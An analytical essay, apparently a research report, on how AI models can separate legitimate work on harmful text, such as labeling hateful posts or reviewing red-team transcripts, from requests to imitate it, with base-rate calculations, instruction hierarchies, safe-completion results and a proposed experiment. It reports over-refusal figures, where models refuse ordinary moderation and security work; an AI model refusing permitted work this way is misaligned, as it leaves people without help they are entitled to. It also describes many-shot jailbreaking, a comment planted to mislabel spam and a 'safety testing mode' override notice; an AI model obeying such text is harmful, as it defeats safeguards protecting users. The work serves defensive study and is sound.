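Suppose that one request in 100 is malicious (q = 0.01) and that a tenth of the malicious users have no good alternative (a = 0.1). Refusing everyone would then be the better policy only if a harmful translation did more than 990 times as much harm as an honest one does good. If none of the malicious users had an alternative (a = 1), the threshold would fall to 99. Translating a hateful post seems unlikely to do even 99 times as much harm as an honest translation does good, but translating detailed instructions for a biological weapon could easily do more than 990 times as much.

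These values of q and a are invented, and neither OpenAI's rules nor the study by Chu and colleagues provides real ones. OpenAI in effect assumes that aH is small. This is plausible for most of the material moderators and researchers handle, but OpenAI applies the exception to all restricted content, including weapon instructions. A separate limit for the most dangerous instructions would fit OpenAI's reasoning better.

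### One leaflet, two requests

The two rules give these results for the analyst's leaflet.

| | Label the leaflet | Translate the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception | Allowed | Probably allowed, with nothing added |
| Stopping rule, taken literally | Stop and report | Stop and report |
| Scoring used by Chu and colleagues | Not a failure | Failure |
| Harmful text in the answer | None | The whole leaflet |

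The stopping rule works badly for the label if a model follows it literally, because the analyst would never find out which platform rule the leaflet breaks. On a more generous reading, the label is the report, and the two rules agree. The scoring method supports that reading, since it counts only harmful answers and a rule number contains nothing harmful. Labels carry some risk, because a propagandist could keep rewording a leaflet until the model found no violation. But refusing to label would do little to prevent this while other classifiers are available, and it would make moderation much harder.

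The translation is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's exception, the model should translate the leaflet without adding a slogan or guessing at a missing line. It also shouldn't make the appeal to young readers more persuasive, although a good translator does this almost automatically when looking for natural English. Under the stopping rule, the recruiter gets no help, but neither does the analyst, who may need to know what the leaflet tells people to do and how soon.

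The analyst could get most of what they need from a literal, line-by-line translation set beside the original, with notes on coded terms. This would count as a failure in the study because it would still contain all the leaflet's claims, but a recruiter would have to rewrite it before handing it out.

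## Signals that could separate analysis from imitation

An analyst and a recruiter could paste in the same leaflet and ask for the same translation, so a model, or a filter in front of it, needs evidence beyond the request to tell them apart. The table lists six signals and the kinds of legitimate work that each helps most and least.

| Signal | Helps most | Helps least | How easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
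| Placement of the examples | Labeling posts, judging transcripts | Novels drafted with the model | Easy |
| Output requested | Labeling posts, judging transcripts | Fiction, synthetic hate speech | Easy, but the user gets only a label |
| Stated purpose | Unclear requests | Synthetic hate speech, some security work | Very easy |
| Developer's instructions | Tools with many users | People who write their own instructions | Easy for developers, hard for their users |
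| Verified identity | Security work | All other work, so far | Hard |
| Account history | Regular users with one kind of work | New users, automated batches | Slow |

Dishonest users can imitate honest framings, so a signal inside the prompt is usually weaker evidence than one from outside it.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Attacks are probably rare among long prompts full of harmful text, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest people. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 such prompts a provider receives are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest prompts. It would flag 95 attacks and 495 honest prompts.

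| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share to about 17%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

The same calculation works for any signal if it uses odds instead of percentages:

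odds after the signal = odds before × (share of attacks with the signal) / (share of honest prompts with the signal)

Here the odds start at 1 to 99. The detector multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so they become 19 to 99, again a probability of about 16%. If attackers state a research purpose exactly as often as honest users do, the ratio is 1 and the statement doesn't change the odds.

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest prompts on average can also have a much higher rate for one kind of work. Suppose 500 of the honest prompts contain red-team transcripts, and the detector flags 300 of them. It then flags only 195 of the other 9,400 honest prompts, or about 2%. Most users would hardly notice the detector, but red-team analysts would lose 60% of their prompts. A rate that high is quite possible, since Claude Fable 5 failed to judge about 63% of the harmful English requests in Azime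 and colleagues' test.

### Where the examples sit

In the labeling prompt the hateful posts are outside data, while in the imitation prompt they are the assistant's own replies. A system could use that difference, and one of OpenAI's rules already depends on it. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override
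2. **System:** other rules from OpenAI, including its system messages
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever built the application
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context can override
6. **No authority:** assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text

A model should treat a command at the lowest level as information and follow it only if a higher-level instruction tells it to. Quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, in a special block for untrusted text, or in a data format such as JSON or XML. If a user pastes text without any of these markers, the model should work out where the text begins and ends and still treat it as quoted.

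OpenAI gives the example of a model that checks blog comments for spam. One comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models saying it is definitely not spam. The model should label it spam. This rule probably survived the October 2026 revision, since Mowshowitz found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

The rule may help a red-team analyst even more than a moderator, because red-team transcripts contain many commands written to manipulate a model. It is less useful to a novelist who drafted a book with the model's help, because the earlier chapters are assistant messages.

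Quoting harmful examples also doesn't make a task acceptable. If an engineer puts 200 hateful posts in a JSON file and asks for 200 more, the model should still refuse, because the request comes from the user.

### Obeying a text and learning from it

A moderator needs the model to ignore any commands in the 200 posts but still learn from the decisions attached to them. A model learns from a text when the text changes the model's estimate of the right answer, which can happen even if the text contains no commands. The rows of ones and zeros in Ackerman and Panickssery's test contained none, but the model still learned to answer "evens" or "odds".

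The rule on quoted text can't stop many-shot jailbreaking, because the invented dialogues in an attack work by example and don't have to contain any instructions. A model could give them no authority and still continue the pattern.

Another, more relevant OpenAI rule from 2025 is that a model shouldn't let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles. So 199 hateful replies in the context shouldn't make the model interpret the ban on hateful content more loosely when it writes the next one. But the rule only describes how a model should behave, and many-shot attacks succeed when training hasn't produced that behavior.

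Having models disregard quoted text altogether would go too far. If the moderator puts the posts and rule numbers in one JSON file, nothing in the file has any authority, including the moderator's own decisions. A model that discarded the file would have only the written policy, without the decisions that settled the borderline cases.

The developer can avoid this by adding one sentence outside the file that tells the model to treat the rule numbers as precedents and ignore any commands in the posts. In a similar example from OpenAI, a developer tells the model to use a customer's saved preferences for style but not for substance. The preferences ask the model to thank the customer in every reply and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the model should thank them but refuse the request.

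It is harder to have a model learn that posts like these break rule 3 without also learning to write them. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to do this through a model's internal activations and failed, which suggests that the two kinds of learning are difficult to separate inside the model. The two may be easier to separate by looking at the model's answer.

### The output requested

When a labeling prompt asks only for a rule number, the answer is harmless whoever asks, so a dishonest user gains little by copying the prompt. The same is true when a red-team analyst asks for a score or an extremism researcher asks whether a word is in-group language.

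In the invented example, the provider could remove many of the false alarms by letting the model answer the 590 flagged prompts and then checking only the answers. If 80% of the 495 honest prompts ask for labels, 396 of them would pass, leaving 99 false alarms and 95 real ones. About half of the remaining alarms would be right, instead of 16%. But this assumes that every flagged attack would produce a visibly harmful answer, and that the checker reads the answer without the 200 posts above it.

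Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, also concentrates on the answer. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model first studies examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer to a harmless request
- a general answer without practical details, when the subject is restricted but not banned
- a refusal with a short reason and some constructive alternatives

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for helpfulness multiplied by safety. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else.

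OpenAI changed the main test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the prompt asks for advice on doing something illegal to whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. A question about the methods car thieves use might have been refused before, but can now get a broad overview of well-known tactics.

### What safe-completion training achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the others. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, it scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale because it offered warnings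 and safe alternatives instead of only refusing.

Another comparison used two public models, GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3, which had refusal training. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled comparison showed one small decline in safety, on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild.

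Another model did most of this grading, so OpenAI also had human reviewers judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers did not see the company's policies. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time.

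These results are good evidence about risky questions but little evidence about moderation, since more than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned wrongdoing and Yuan and colleagues didn't report results by task.

### Why it should suit labels better than stories

The reward gives a reason to expect good results on labeling. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a correct rule number gets 1.0 for both helpfulness and safety, while a polite refusal gets 0.3 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. The reward is then 1.0 for the label and 0.3 for the refusal, so training should strongly favor the label.

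Suppose an engineer asks for a new hateful post to train a classifier. The post might get 1.0 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of zero, while the courteous refusal still gets 0.3. Training therefore favors refusing or doing a related but harmless task. A model that wrote a rebuttal of hate speech instead might score well for indirect helpfulness, but this kind of task flipping puts wrong labels in a training set.

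A violent chapter falls between the two, because its reward depends on how much weight the grader gives to the artistic context.

GPT-5's record on labeling is worse than the theory predicts. It refused to classify about 22% of the posts in Sun and colleagues' test, though far fewer after they reframed the task. Two details of its training could help explain this. The model learned to answer directly when a request is "purely harmless and poses no material risk", and a prompt containing hate speech may not look purely harmless, even if the task is. The graders also scored each answer together with its prompt, so a hateful prompt might have lowered the safety score of a harmless label. Both explanations are guesses, but OpenAI could check the second by having its graders score the same answer, a rule number, after a hateful post and after a harmless one.

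*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This may help someone who has asked a risky question, but not a moderation tool that needs a digit as a label, because even a well-explained refusal doesn't contain one.

### A stated purpose

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and a stated purpose can change how they respond. For example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could use the same list, but it considers this misuse by the person, which may lead to action against their account, rather than an error by the model.

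A harmful stated purpose is much better evidence of a user's intent than a good one, because anyone can claim a good purpose but few honest people claim a harmful one. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should stop helping, even with general information it would normally give.

A good purpose also doesn't justify every kind of help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The goal is fine, but the model should refuse to help with the forgery and offer other ways to speed up the claim. The engineer who wants synthetic hate speech is in much the same position, and a model might offer to label real posts instead.

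For work on existing text, the evidence is mixed on whether stating a purpose prevents refusals. Llama refused to define extremist terms mainly when the prompt lacked the full research motivation. But stating a research purpose often failed to prevent refusals involving interviews with survivors, and claims of authorization seemed to hurt network defenders. An honest user should probably still state a purpose, since the model can use it to judge what kind of answer would be useful, even if it doesn't prevent a refusal.

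### The developer's instructions and filter settings

A developer's instructions outrank a user's, so they can limit what a tool does for everyone who uses it. Suppose a platform builds a tool and uses the developer message to give the model its moderation policy and instruct it to answer only with a rule number. If one of the platform's moderators asks for a new hateful post, both OpenAI's rule on hateful content and the developer's instruction give the model a reason to refuse. If the moderator asks it to label a vile post, the developer message makes clear that this is the tool's job.

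The signal is weaker when one person writes both messages. OpenAI notes that a model in an API application can't tell whether there is a user distinct from the developer. A dishonest developer can write any message, but some rules still hold. In another of OpenAI's examples, sexual content involving minors stays prohibited even when the system message contains a "safety testing mode" notice and an instruction to ignore all safety policies.

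Developers can sometimes change the filter as well. In Tekgürler's test, turning off Gemini's filter helped with the Ottoman war memoir. It would presumably help with a crime novel too, though the model's own refusals would remain.

Such a setting is also blunt, because a developer who turns off the hate-speech filter to let the labeling prompt through also turns it off for the imitation prompt. This matters very little for a tool that can output only a digit, but it could matter a great deal for a public chatbot, so the developer's choice of filter settings should depend on what the tool can produce.

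### Verified identity

In cybersecurity, companies have started to check who the user is before deciding what the model may do. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to extend the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, along with a more permissive model for approved users. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access to sensitive abilities.

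OpenAI now offers this access under the name Daybreak, with two levels of approval.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Adults, organizations and governments | Businesses and other enterprises |
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks on one's own systems, vulnerability research |
| Models with fewer refusals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Also GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and specialized security models |

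OpenAI reviews each application, considering the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved applicants get the access only after an administrator enables it, and it must also be on for the particular request. It is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, and some safeguards remain even when it is on.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with three tiers. Anthropic's generally available models, including Claude Opus 5.5, block most cybersecurity work by default to limit malicious use, but vetted professionals face fewer blocks. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and the program covers work such as incident response and reverse-engineering malware.

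These programs could help defenders like those in Campbell and colleagues' study, who were often refused when they asked about malware. But independent analysts usually can't get Daybreak Red, so they face the same safeguards as everyone else when they use the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

Both programs are for security work, so they don't help moderators, extremism researchers or novelists. A similar program for moderation would be possible, but it would need different terms from Daybreak's. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in customer-facing products, and the same rule would prevent companies that sell moderation tools to other platforms from using their access in those tools.

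Giving vetted users a less restricted model would probably suit synthetic data work better than relying on any signal in the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 rules that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing and red-teaming, but it requires its public models to follow the rules. A vetted engineer who needs hateful posts to train a classifier is a reasonable candidate for a less restricted model, because no wording of the request would distinguish the engineer from a propagandist.

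Verification has drawbacks for honest people too. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. A researcher with confidential interviews might be unable to accept such monitoring, and a novelist might not want to. People without an employer or institution may also find it harder to prove what they do.

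The invented detector shows how much verification could achieve. Suppose half of the 9,900 honest prompts come from verified users, but only one of the 100 attacks does. If the provider exempts verified users from the detector, false alarms fall from 495 to about 248, and missed attacks rise from 5 to about 6. That is an excellent tradeoff for the provider, but unverified honest users are no better off, and they may be worse off if the provider then decides it can apply a stricter filter to all unverified users.

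### Account history

A history of similar work can make an unclear request easier to interpret. If someone has spent months asking a model to label abusive posts and then pastes in 200 new ones without instructions, they probably want labels. A novelist's earlier chapters, in the same conversation or in the model's memory of past conversations, are better evidence of a real book than the user's claim to be writing one.

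Under OpenAI's October 2026 rules, according to KIberblick, a model shouldn't use information from earlier conversations just because it is available, or turn a one-time request into a lasting preference. Its inferences about a user must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Earlier conversations can therefore help a model guess which harmless task the user means, but they can't make a forbidden task acceptable.

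Many honest users have no history. A new moderator has none, and a tool that sends each batch of posts as a separate API request may give the model no record of earlier batches. History can also count against honest users, because a red team's account is full of the kinds of requests that providers look for to detect abuse. The lab that reported losing its API access over research on harmful content may be an example.

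A convincing history of past conversations is harder to fake than a stated purpose because an attacker would need time to build one. But a model usually can't verify that old conversations were honest, so a provider that relied heavily on them would also end up trusting patient attackers.

### A matched test

Most of these signals are supported by plausible arguments but few measurements. Researchers could measure several of them by keeping the harmful examples fixed and changing the surrounding context.

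An experiment could start with 200 real hateful posts from an existing dataset, each labeled with the number of the platform rule it breaks. Every prompt would draw on the same posts and rule numbers, while three other things varied.

| Variable | Settings |
|---|---|
| Task | Label another post; translate another post; write a new post that breaks a rule |
| Placement | All examples in one quoted block; posts in user messages and numbers in assistant messages; numbers in user messages and posts in assistant messages |
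| Number of examples | 0, 10, 50 or 200 |

Placement can't vary when there are no examples, so each task has ten conditions and the whole test has 30. If each condition has 300 final requests, every model gets 9,000 prompts. Three hundred requests are enough to estimate a 5% refusal rate in one condition to within about 2.5 percentage points. At 50 tokens a post, the examples would total about 35 million tokens per model, which most research groups could afford.

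The posts to be labeled should include some that resemble hate speech but aren't, such as a victim's account that quotes abuse. Otherwise a model could score well by labeling every post hateful.

For each condition, the researchers would record three results:

- **Refusals**, with the model's own refusals counted separately from blocks by a filter
- **Accuracy**, with every refusal counted as a wrong answer and the near misses also reported separately
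- **Harmful output**, meaning harmful material that the model added, so that a faithful translation doesn't count

It is important to record all three because it's easy to improve one at the expense of the others. Yuan and colleagues similarly graded safety and helpfulness side by side. They left unsafe answers out of their helpfulness scores, which was reasonable for their purpose, but a moderation test should include refusals, since the refused posts may be the hardest.

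A single number could summarize how well a model tells analysis from imitation:

D = (share of writing requests that produce no new harmful text) − (share of labeling requests that produce no usable label)

A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that complies with everything (0 − 0). A model that always labels and never writes a hateful post scores 1. The formula has to exclude translation because people disagree about whether a model should do it.

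D may fall as the number of examples rises. If it falls because the model refuses more labeling requests, the model is reacting to the amount of harmful text. If it falls because the model writes more hateful posts, the examples are overcoming its safety training. These problems would need different remedies, so researchers should publish both parts of D as well as D itself.

Red-team analysts could use the placement results immediately. If refusals to label posts rise only when the posts are in assistant messages, an analyst could avoid many of them by pasting transcripts in as one quoted block. If refusals are just as common with the quoted block, formatting isn't the problem, and the analyst may need a different model.

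A control with 200 harmless posts of the same length, labeled by topic, would separate the effect of harmful text from the effect of a long prompt. The researchers could also use it to check whether refusal training has taught the model a cruder rule, which is to stop learning from examples once they contain harmful text. A model that followed this rule would label more accurately as the number of harmless examples grew, but not as the number of hateful ones did.

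Researchers could use the same design to test the effect of a stated purpose, by adding one sentence about research to half of the prompts. They could also test a defense such as SafeEnd by running everything with and without it. Verified identity is usually harder to test because researchers would need both approved and ordinary accounts. For security work, though, one approved team could use Daybreak's switch to send the same malware sample twice, first with reduced refusals on and then with them off.
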